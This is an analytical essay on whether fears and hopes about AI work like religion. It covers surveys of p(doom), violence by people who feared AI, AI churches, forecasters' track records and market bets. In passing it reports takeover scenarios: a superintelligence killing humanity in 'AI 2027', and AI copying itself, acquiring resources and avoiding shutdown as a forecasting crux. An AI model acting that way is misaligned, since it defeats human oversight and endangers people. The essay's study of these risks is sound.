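A Swiss study appears to offer more direct evidence of a religion of technology. Latzer, Festic and colleagues (2025), in *The Transforming Relationship Between Humans and Technology*, surveyed 1,078 internet users aged 14 and over between June and August 2025. They asked whether there would one day be general-purpose AI applications "superior to humans in most or almost all areas of life". Some 45% agreed, 28% disagreed and 27% did not know. Of those who agreed, 59% expected such AI within five years. The Swiss broadcaster SRF reported the 45%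 as believers in a future superintelligence, although the question did not use that word and described a less capable AI than most definitions of superintelligence require.

Most people who hold this belief do not seem to be transhumanists, although Latzer's team treats it as a sign of transhumanism. Only 21% of respondents thought that technologies merging biology and computing could deliberately develop human abilities, 14% saw a moral duty to use them, and 8% thought they could solve almost all of society's problems. 60% expected superhuman AI to harm humanity, while 17% expected it to do good. Transhumanists predict superhuman AI, but so do many people who dread it. A forecast about what machines will be able to do is not an article of faith just because a movement with religious features also makes it.

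The team also looked for an "implicit digital everyday religion" in how people use their favourite online services, meaning behaviour that looks religious from outside even if the users would not call it that. About a quarter began and ended their days with these services, and 8% said the services helped them understand their purpose in life. Some 23% sometimes felt that a "higher, inexplicable instance" controlled the suggestions they received, down from 30% in 2023. This functional definition of religion is very loose. Somebody who checks the weather every morning and night would fit part of it, and users who sense a higher power behind TikTok's suggestions may have the company in mind.

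### Whether religious people worry more

Religious Americans worry about AI slightly more than other Americans do. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) analysed a May 2024 survey of 1,330 US adults, matched to the census on age, sex, education, region and race. People rated how religious they were and how much eight possible results of AI worried them, both on seven-point scales. After adjustment for education, income, party, trust in science and other differences, each extra point of religiosity went with 0.08 points more concern, a gap of about half a point between the least and most religious people.

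Despite that extra worry, religiosity had no clear relationship with support for developing AI, or with whether people thought its benefits outweighed its risks. The eight outcomes had little to do with doom, and included fake election videos, phone scams, robot doctors and kindergarten robots that look like kittens. The closest to a doomer's concern was that robots might become conscious, but MIRI's argument does not depend on AI being conscious.

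Other polls of the public mostly point in the same direction. In January 2024 the American Bible Society surveyed 2,506 adults and found practising Christians more concerned about AI than the general public, according to Christian Today's *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial intelligence*. An earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll about AI's danger to humanity, which Business Insider covered in 2023, found evangelicals among the most worried. Lifeway Research's September 2025 survey of 1,200 Protestant churchgoers found 67% of evangelicals concerned, against 55% of other churchgoers. This survey is less relevant because their concern was about what AI would do to their faith, as Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI's Impact on Christianity* explains.

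The pattern can reverse among people who work on AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compared the views of the public and AI researchers on whether governments should allow AI that has experiences of its own. More religious members of the public were more likely to support bans, while more religious researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage such systems.

These findings don't fit either religious explanation well. Belief in Christian prophecy might account for a small part of the public's unease, but half a point on a seven-point scale leaves most of it unexplained. If Sankar is right about lost faith, nonreligious people should be more drawn to AI as a saviour, but these surveys asked about worry instead. He could also say he was talking about Silicon Valley. A sample of 1,330 Americans may not include any rationalists, and few members of LessWrong would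 score high on religiosity.

In experiments cited by Palm and colleagues, Karataş and Cutright (2023) found that thinking about God made people more willing to accept recommendations from AI systems. This need not contradict the surveys, because being religious is different from briefly thinking about God, and accepting advice from a machine is different from approving of AI in general. Palm and colleagues also mention a study across 68 countries by Jackson and colleagues (2023), in which exposure to automation seemed to lead to a decline in religion. If so, technology may affect people's faith as well as faith affecting how people respond to technology.

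These experiments hardly bear on the charge that doomers or techno-optimists hold a religion, because nobody in them became more or less convinced that AI would kill everyone or end scarcity. Researchers could test the charge better by reminding some people of God or of their own death, then asking them and a control group for their p(doom). A large effect would show that religious feelings can change people's estimates, but not that they produced the views of Yudkowsky or Andreessen, who have each spent years on the subject.

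### How far the worry has spread

By September 2026, worry about extinction from AI extended far beyond effective altruists and rationalists. Days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made national news, Politico commissioned a poll of about 2,100 US adults. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 63% saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity: 17% thought it almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Nearly half wanted to pause the development of advanced AI, and 31% wanted it to continue. Some of these people were probably reacting to that week's headlines, but worry this widespread is harder to explain by what happens inside the effective altruist and rationalist communities.

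The opinions of AI researchers are better evidence, because they know the technology. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published in leading AI venues. They gave different groups different versions of the extinction question, one of which asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

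Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take the survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took a doomer's perspective and argued that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens to cause it. He had some grounds for suspicion, since Harlan Stewart, a co-author of the survey, later went to work for MIRI. About one in seven of those invited took part. Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others, but such a check can easily miss people who decline because they find the topic silly.

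Open-ended questions produce very different results. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, describes a University College London survey that let researchers name their own concerns. Just 3% mentioned catastrophe of this kind. Both results could be right, since somebody who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may still mention misinformation first because it is already happening. A functional definition of religion would require people to organise their lives around the fear, and the low figure suggests that most AI researchers do not.

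The same article reports that only 21% of experts had heard of Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, and that the most worried experts knew the most about AI safety theory. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) was designed to examine this link. Doomers can conclude that experts who learn the argument find it convincing. Critics can answer that the people who read the argument were already inclined to believe it, much as Christians know more theology than atheists do. A single survey can't separate these explanations. It would be better to follow researchers over several years, before and after they met the argument.

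The newest poll of researchers is small and does not include p(doom) estimates. Between October 1st and 9th, 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, adds that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

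The 2023 survey is still the standard comparison for probability estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used it in November 2026 as the human benchmark for answers from 241 language models. The models learned from what people have written, so their 10% is hardly an independent estimate. In the more recent *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. These results sound more alarming than the survey's, but "catastrophe" there could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, far short of extinction.

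Worry about extinction is therefore not confined to one community, but near-certainty is much rarer among AI researchers. Their median estimate is 5%, far below the 90% or more that MIRI's leaders give. People who seek out the subject also give higher estimates than the field as a whole. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average before the discussion was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The event's survey used a slightly different question and came more than two years later, but some of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. Critics who suspect that a community amplifies its members' fears have a better case against the highest estimates than against the worry itself.

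### Violence by people who feared AI

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, identifies the suspect as Daniel Moreno-Gama. Before the attack, he told reporters from the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". Abrams also describes a manifesto that predicted humanity's destruction and listed AI executives to kill. If this account is right, the attacker acted on the doomers' forecast.

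The suspect had a slight connection to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. He had joined its server on the chat service Discord and written about 30 messages, according to Shapira, who is a member. As Shapira remembered it, the suspect had hinted that he might take matters into his own hands, and other members had told him clearly that the group did not do that. Shapira called the attack "extremely bad, extremely unacceptable", and also condemned a later shooting at or near Altman's house. He has an obvious interest in defending the group, but anyone can join a chat server in a few minutes, and a cult normally controls its followers much more closely.

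Shapira was debating Steven Balik, an investor who thinks Yudkowsky called for bombing when he wrote about airstrikes on rogue data centres. Shapira replied that Yudkowsky was describing how governments might enforce a treaty. Shapira is right about the text, and an individual who attacks with a petrol bomb is not doing what it describes. But a reader who becomes convinced that a few executives are about to kill everyone may still decide that violence is justified, so it is reasonable to ask whether such forecasts make violence more likely, even when the forecasters oppose it.

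Abrams thinks apocalyptic beliefs lead to violence, and compares the fear of AI with the apocalyptic ideas of the Islamic State and of white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse. Another example is Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who sent bombs for nearly 20 years because he thought industrial technology was a disaster for humanity. All these examples come from people already known for violence, so they cannot show how often apocalyptic belief leads to it. Abrams also cites Pew's finding on how many Americans believe we are living in the end times, but those Americans would number about 100 million, and almost all of them are peaceful.

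The Zizians are the other case that critics often raise. Abrams describes them as a cult-like group with links to six deaths. Their leader, Ziz LaSota, came out of the rationalist community and began to favour violence as a way of stopping AI. The word "cult" fits this group far better than it fits PauseAI. But Abrams does not connect any of the six deaths to an attempt to stop AI, and adds that LaSota does not represent rationalists as a whole. The case is good evidence that the rationalist community once produced a dangerous splinter group, but weaker evidence that fear of AI was the reason.

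### Chants and churches

Critics of the optimists tell stranger stories, though none involves a death. The best known is about Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who reportedly saw himself as a kind of spiritual leader and had employees chant "Feel the AGI!" *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird*, in the German newspaper taz, repeats the story as a sign that some developers mistake their daily work for God's. AGI was the company's central purpose, and chanting about it can be a ritual. But sales teams and football crowds also chant, and employees may join in because their boss is present.

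Some groups call themselves churches. The Turing Church wants to use technology to bring God into existence. SRF notes that it has a Discord server, a Facebook page and a newsletter, but no altar or steeple. The group says it is a place where science and religion meet, so calling it religious is hardly an accusation. According to taz, the Church of AI plans to build an AI agent that would support, care for and control its community. It promises to combine the aim of religion with the method of science, which was the motto of a journal that the occultist Aleister Crowley founded in 1909.

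Nobody has shown that many people belong to these churches. A newsletter subscriber may be a worshipper, a sceptic or a journalist. For Way of the Future, the only figure is Anthony Levandowski's own claim of a couple of thousand people. Even if he is right, far more people expect AI to bring large benefits. Andreessen names patron saints, but he does not ask his readers to worship a machine. Members of the Christian prayer groups at Google DeepMind that taz mentions are presumably praying to God, so those groups should not count as evidence of AI worship.

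### Judging a movement by a few of its members

A case counts against a whole movement only if a large enough share of its members took part or other members endorse the behaviour. The behaviour also has to be more common in the movement than in similar groups.

| Case | People involved | Reaction of others | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Altman's home | One suspect | PauseAI members rejected his hints, by Shapira's account | Attacks by supporters of other protest movements |
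| Zizians | One leader and a small circle | Abrams calls LaSota unrepresentative of rationalists | Violent splinter groups from other online communities |
| "Feel the AGI" | Sutskever and an unknown number of staff | Some colleagues joined in | Chants and slogans at other ambitious companies |
| Way of the Future | About 2,000, by its founder's count | No sign of wide support among optimists | Small new churches with other beliefs |
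| Turing Church | Unknown | No sign of wide support among optimists | Other online spiritual groups |

None of these cases comes with a reliable rate, and one estimated from a single event would be very imprecise. If a movement produces one attack in a year, and attacks happen independently at a steady underlying rate, the usual 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one attack every 40 years to more than five a year. A critic would then have to divide by the number of members, which is also uncertain. In the Politico poll, the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity would amount to about 45 million American adults. Violence among doomers is extraordinarily rare if all of those people count as doomers, but the rate is much higher, by an unknown amount, if only committed campaigners count.

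Even if few members commit attacks, membership could still be linked to a higher risk of violence. Suppose one young man in 100,000 commits a political attack each year, but the figure within some movement is one in 10,000. Members' risk would be ten times the usual, although 9,999 in 10,000 would harm nobody. The difference might arise because the movement attracts troubled people, not because it makes them violent. PauseAI would have good reason to watch for members who talk about acting alone, but the typical member would still be harmless.

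News coverage makes the problem worse because reporters write about the man with the firebomb and ignore the thousands of people who wrote to their representatives. A church that worships AI also makes a better story than an engineer who thinks AI will make medicine cheaper. To find out whether doomers or techno-optimists behave like a cult, researchers would have to survey random samples of both groups, and of climate campaigners or cryptocurrency investors for comparison. They could ask everyone the same questions, such as whether they had cut off their families, handed over their savings or felt afraid to leave.

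## Whether each side revises its forecasts

Critics who call a view of AI religious often mean that no evidence could change it. That is easier to test than a likeness to the Book of Revelation, because forecasters leave a public record. Four checks are useful:

- Does the person make predictions with dates, so that they can fail?
- Does the person say in advance what would change their mind?
- Does the person revise in public when new evidence arrives?
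- Does the person act on the belief, even at some cost?

A forecast can pass all four checks and still be wrong, and some of the checks are easier to pass than they look. Prophets often announce a new date after the old one passes, so a revision shows openness to evidence only if evidence prompted it and different evidence could have moved the forecast the other way. Acting on a belief, as martyrs do, shows sincerity but not openness to evidence.

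### Yudkowsky's reversal and early predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky has changed his mind more dramatically than almost anyone else in the dispute. In 2000 he helped found the institute that became MIRI in order to build superintelligence quickly. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He gave up that assumption in the early 2000s, and in 2008 he published a series of blog posts explaining why he had been badly wrong. This history is evidence that he can revise his views. It does not rule out the comparison with religion, because he changed his mind by thinking about the problem rather than in response to a failed experiment, and religious converts also change their minds completely.

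Some of Yudkowsky's early forecasts failed. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected several in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He was young, but the nanotechnology forecast deserves some weight because his present warning about AI also predicts that a new technology will cause extinction by default.

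Yudkowsky did better with a later prediction. He and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, each estimated the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16% and Christiano about 8%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is modest evidence that Yudkowsky understood the pace of progress better, since he had thought the result at least twice as likely.

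His forecast of extinction does worse on the first two checks. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that people can sometimes predict how a process will end without knowing when, as with an ice cube melting in hot water. They may be right, but without a date, there is no day by which the forecast can be shown to have failed.

Yudkowsky's 99.5% also means that only very strong evidence should change his mind. Under Bayes' rule, a person should multiply the odds of a claim by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 99.5% is odds of 199 to 1, so to bring him to even odds, the evidence would have to be 199 times more likely if humanity will survive than if it will not. Good behaviour by today's models is far weaker evidence than that, because he expects weak systems to behave well whether or not strong ones would. A breakthrough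 in controlling AI might be enough, since he and Soares warn about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques.

On the fourth check, doomers can point to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and has since pledged to donate his equity, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, still works there. He may believe he can reduce the danger from inside. But if both leaving and staying count as acting on the belief, the check isn't very informative about people in their position.

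### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, specialises in forecasting dates. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. The title caused some confusion. As Steven Pinker notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), 2027 was the authors' most likely single year, and the dates by which they gave even odds (their medians) were somewhat later.

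The group has since revised its dates several times, using two milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher is more advanced, so that the company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without it.

| Published | Forecast |
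|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year, with medians somewhat later |
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | His median moves to the middle of 2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again; he gives even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development |

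In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters reminded readers that they had promised to revise their timelines in both directions, and they did so. They also criticised their own method, which extrapolated from the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted that nobody knew what task length corresponded to an Automated Coder. They added estimates based on companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

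New evidence prompted the November revision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that this put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They clearly passed the third check by publishing quickly, warning that the modelling might contain errors and asking readers for corrections.

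However, outsiders cannot examine all the evidence. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might stop the acceleration. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the chance of an AI takeover at around 40%, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt's fear of AI had evidently not led him to exaggerate its progress.

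The writer Ramez Naam thinks the forecasters have overreacted to benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks a computer can grade, while data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in ordinary, messy work. He found that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* implied. Mowshowitz shares the forecasters' fears but is less confident than they are. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

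An uneventful 2027 would be only limited evidence against the group. Suppose one forecaster gives a 55% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives that year and a sceptic gives 5%. If it doesn't arrive, an observer should roughly double the odds in the sceptic's favour, because the sceptic gave that outcome 95% and the forecaster gave it 45%. If it does arrive, the observer should multiply the odds in the forecaster's favour by 11. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #194* that it would be fair for the group to lose some credibility after an uneventful 2027, but not all of it, and he is more believable because he says this before the year begins.

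### When AI arrives and whether it kills

None of the dates in the table is a forecast of extinction. The probability of a catastrophe from superhuman AI is the probability that such AI arrives multiplied by the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. Somebody who keeps the second figure at 20% but raises the first from 50% to 90% should raise their overall estimate from 10% to 18%. METR's estimate of how fast research is going can justify changing the first figure, but changing the second requires evidence about what very capable systems try to do and whether people can control them.

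A forecaster's estimate of extinction risk can fall even as AI becomes more capable. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put the chance that AI would cause extinction at about a third in 2023. AI then became far more capable, but by June 2026 he had lowered his estimate to 20%, according to a Chinese news report on his dispute with Steven Pinker, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

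Pinker complains that Alexander's extinction estimate has no date. A few people do give dates. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who sees perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI will stop people living normally. His forecast covers war and the release of bioweapons as well as death and enslavement, so people could survive to confirm that it came true. If none of this happens by November 2027, that will be only slight evidence against him, since he gave that outcome about an 80% chance. Many such forecasts would be needed to judge his calibration, or anyone else's.

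### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil has given dates for longer than any other optimist. In 1999 he predicted human-level AI by 2029, and in 2005 he set the singularity for 2045. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would, by 2029, pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. He also acts on his beliefs, having signed up with a cryonics company and taking scores of supplements a day in the hope of living long enough to benefit.

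Kurzweil hasn't changed his two main dates, but a forecaster needs to revise only when the evidence turns against the forecast. In 1999 many experts thought 2029 was absurdly early, and the AI Futures Project now expects something more powerful sooner. His record on details is weaker. He reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. In 2013 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers assess predictions for the same year, and only about 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". For the 2019 predictions, the figure was about a quarter. Keeping his dates was therefore reasonable, but Kurzweil judges his own results generously, and a good forecast about AI doesn't show that his forecasts about immortality are reliable.

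### Pinker's doubts

Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has doubted AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026 Alexander compared three of his statements with what happened next. In 2019, around the time of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, Pinker was sceptical that such systems would become much more intelligent. In 2022, when GPT-3 was failing at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two others on a table, he guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did. In 2023 he noted that AI could not work out that somebody alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations.

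Alexander is Pinker's opponent and chose the quotations, but his account of 2022 has independent support. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in that exchange, wrote at the time that Pinker was among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities (*scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*). Pinker's doubts had no dates, so Alexander could not score them as strictly as Kurzweil's forecasts, but they were still directionally wrong three times.

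Pinker has publicly revised some of what he expects from AI, but he does not accept the forecast of extinction. IT之家 reports that he acknowledged underestimating how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He now takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful engineering, independent oversight and human control.

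Whether Pinker should have revised his view further depends on which of his arguments it mainly rested on. He says that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Rapid progress has made this a weaker reason to feel safe. He also says that doomers confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and no result in mathematics is evidence for or against that.

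Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces an earlier, more general complaint from Pinker that doomers pile one dubious assumption on another. Long chains of assumptions deserve suspicion, but five steps that are each 70% likely, given the ones before, still produce a probability of about 17%, close to Alexander's figure. To argue for a probability near zero, Pinker has to show that at least one step is very unlikely.

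Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate, with a bet on the audience's vote. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and asked whether bets shouldn't be on verifiable predictions instead. He was right, and a list of dated predictions from each man would be more useful than a vote.

### A probability of zero

Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who posts about AI from an optimistic viewpoint, went further than Pinker in a November 2026 interview with Shapira. He first gave a p(doom) of probably 0% and at most 5%, then settled on "literally zero" by 2050. He argued that no single AI can take control of the future because many companies and AI systems compete, and somebody has to pay for every data centre.

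Shapira asked Narayanan whether an incident far more shocking than the Hugging Face break-in could persuade him. Narayanan named nothing that would change his mind. He said that he already expected much crazier things and that all biological creatures might die, but he completely ruled out the death of all humans. He gives a 5% chance that people will have discarded every human body for silicon by 2050, so he may think that people who moved into machines would still be alive.

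Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster who puts the probability of AI doom at exactly zero can never raise it, whatever the evidence, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such probabilities "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Yudkowsky's 99.5% is extreme, but evidence could still change it. People often say "zero" when they mean "too small to worry about", though, and a forecaster who means that could give a small number instead.

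Narayanan also argued that at least four billion people don't believe in doom by 2050 and that all economists agree with him. Noah Smith, who writes about economics, had told Shapira on the same podcast that he put the chance of doom at 0.1%. Narayanan has changed his mind on other matters. He once put "e/acc" in his online profile but removed it within a year, after reading Nick Land and deciding that the movement's ideas were irrational and too hostile to humanity.

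### A debate that changed almost nothing

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, tested whether the two sides could persuade each other. The concerned group consisted of experts, and the sceptical group consisted mainly of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events over short periods. In 2023, the 22 participants debated for weeks and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

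The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times as high at the end. Many participants said the debate hadn't caused even these small changes.

The organisers found little sign that the disagreement persisted because of laziness or misunderstanding. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at around 90%. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but participants estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. Most of the disagreement concerned what would happen after 2030 and reflected different assumptions about how the world works. Sceptics trusted the historical pattern of slow change and thought extinction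 was an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. The concerned group thought that creating something smarter than humans was the extraordinary step, so its makers should have to prove it safe. Amodei's demand for stronger evidence has met the same reply.

The sceptical superforecasters refused to converge as much as the doomers did, so that refusal can't mark only the doomers as religious. Both groups named evidence that would change their forecasts but expected little of it soon. They were closer on the chance of broader harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. The doomers put that chance at 40% and the superforecasters at 30%.

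In 2025 the institute published a follow-up to a larger forecasting tournament it had held in 2022. Superforecasters had estimated a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had estimated 8.6%. Both groups had underestimated progress. But participants who did better on short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the others, so a good record on AI progress would not show whose p(doom) to trust.

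### Betting on the end of the world

Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes for Marginal Revolution, has proposed a different test. As Shapira recounts in a discussion with the writer Robert Wright, Cowen argues that doomers should buy put options, which gain value when share prices fall. On this argument, doomers who don't bet perhaps don't believe what they say. And if doomers are right, investors with billions at stake seem to have missed the danger.

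Cowen's argument can survive the objection that nobody would be alive to collect on a bet on extinction, because a put option could pay out earlier if other investors took fright before the disaster. But some doomers expect no such warning. In *AI 2027*, the Dow Jones index passes one million, about 20 times its present level, before the AI turns on humanity. Somebody who believed that story should buy shares, because a put option would lose money as the market rose and its holder would die before it could pay out.

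Shapira also replies that ordinary share prices are compatible with doom. He valued the companies in the S&P 500 index on a doomer's assumptions and got about 20 times their expected annual earnings, which is roughly the market price. A simple formula shows how this can happen. If companies pay out all their earnings, the ratio of price to earnings is

1 / (r + h − g)

where r is the annual return investors require, h is the yearly chance that everything ends, and g is the growth rate of earnings. With r at 7%, g at 2% and no chance of doom, the ratio is 20. With a 10% yearly chance of doom and growth of 12%, it is also 20. Share prices alone therefore can't distinguish a quiet future from one with both a boom and a serious danger.

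Interest rates are a better test, and Shapira concedes that Cowen has a stronger case there. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish explained why in 2023. People who expect to die soon or to become much richer have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher returns. Long-term interest rates, adjusted for inflation, should therefore rise if investors expect either doom or abundance. The three economists concluded that markets expected neither soon. This counts equally against Yudkowsky's forecast and Musk's forecast that money won't matter in 2036. But investors can be wrong about AI, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia rose more than tenfold over the next few years.

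A bet on extinction can also work if the sceptic pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by January 1st, 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky gains on average only if the chance of doom by then is above 50%. If he could earn 2% a year above inflation on the money, the threshold falls to about 35%. The bet commits him to a date, which he otherwise avoids, though the sum is small for someone with his convictions. Larger bets would be more informative, but the sceptic would have to trust the doomer to keep enough money to repay them, and someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save.

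## What a likeness to religion says about whether a forecast is true

Bets and track records cannot yet show who is right about extinction, so critics often point out that people have been predicting the end of the world for about two thousand years and have always been wrong. If the warning about AI is another prediction of this kind, it is probably wrong too. Unlike complaints about doomers' language or social lives, this argument is about whether their forecast is true.

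### The argument from failed prophecies

In *The AI messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the political scientist Ryan Briggs (2022) compared the belief that a superintelligent AI will soon arrive and transform the world to religious claims that an apocalypse is near. He worried that effective altruists were repeating the habits of religious movements and might end up with a messiah of their own.

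*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the same forum by a student of philosophy and religion, argues that because apocalyptic forecasts have such a bad record, anyone who makes a new one should show how it differs from the failures and why the difference makes it more credible. The essay says climate scientists meet this standard. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming and ten matched the observed rate. The essay says AI researchers do not meet it, because they have promised too much since the 1950s. Japan, for example, put $850 million into its Fifth Generation computer project, which ended in disappointment in 1992.

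The test is fair, but the essay applies it unevenly. The climate models forecast temperatures, not extinction, so their success is little evidence of whether climate change could end humanity. The failed AI forecasts were also about capabilities rather than extinction, and they expected capable machines too soon. More recently, forecasters have underestimated AI, for example at the Mathematical Olympiad.

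Thelot draws the boldest conclusion from the historical record, that warnings about AI matter less for policy and more as an expression of old anxieties. Wikipedia lists more than 200 dates on which somebody expected the world to end, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. Thelot finds the same story in these predictions as in talk of AI: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. But Thelot completes the story only by combining two camps. The flawed human body and the final utopia come from transhumanists and optimists, while the threat of extinction comes from doomers.

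Earlier warnings about technology are a closer comparison for AI doom than the Book of Revelation. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor dates the first popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation to the years after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would do most of the damage. Bombers did destroy cities in the Second World War, but the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, fought with pikes and muskets. Later generations feared nuclear fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and a planet too hot to live on.

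Landau-Taylor thinks these fears follow a pattern. Intellectuals describe something that could in principle destroy civilisation, and usually reason well within their assumptions. Some of them then argue, on weaker grounds, that it may happen within a decade or two, and activists and journalists drop the caveats. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument. He says that technology's power to destroy has kept growing since 1918 and that each forecast needs judging on its technical merits, and he does not conclude that AI is safe.

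Some of the predictions he cites also failed partly because people acted. In the 1970s most rich countries made industry filter its smoke and treat its waste, and manufacturers later replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. When a warning persuades people to remove a danger, it can look afterwards like a false alarm. Doomers who want governments to ban superintelligence hope their warnings will prevent disaster in the same way.

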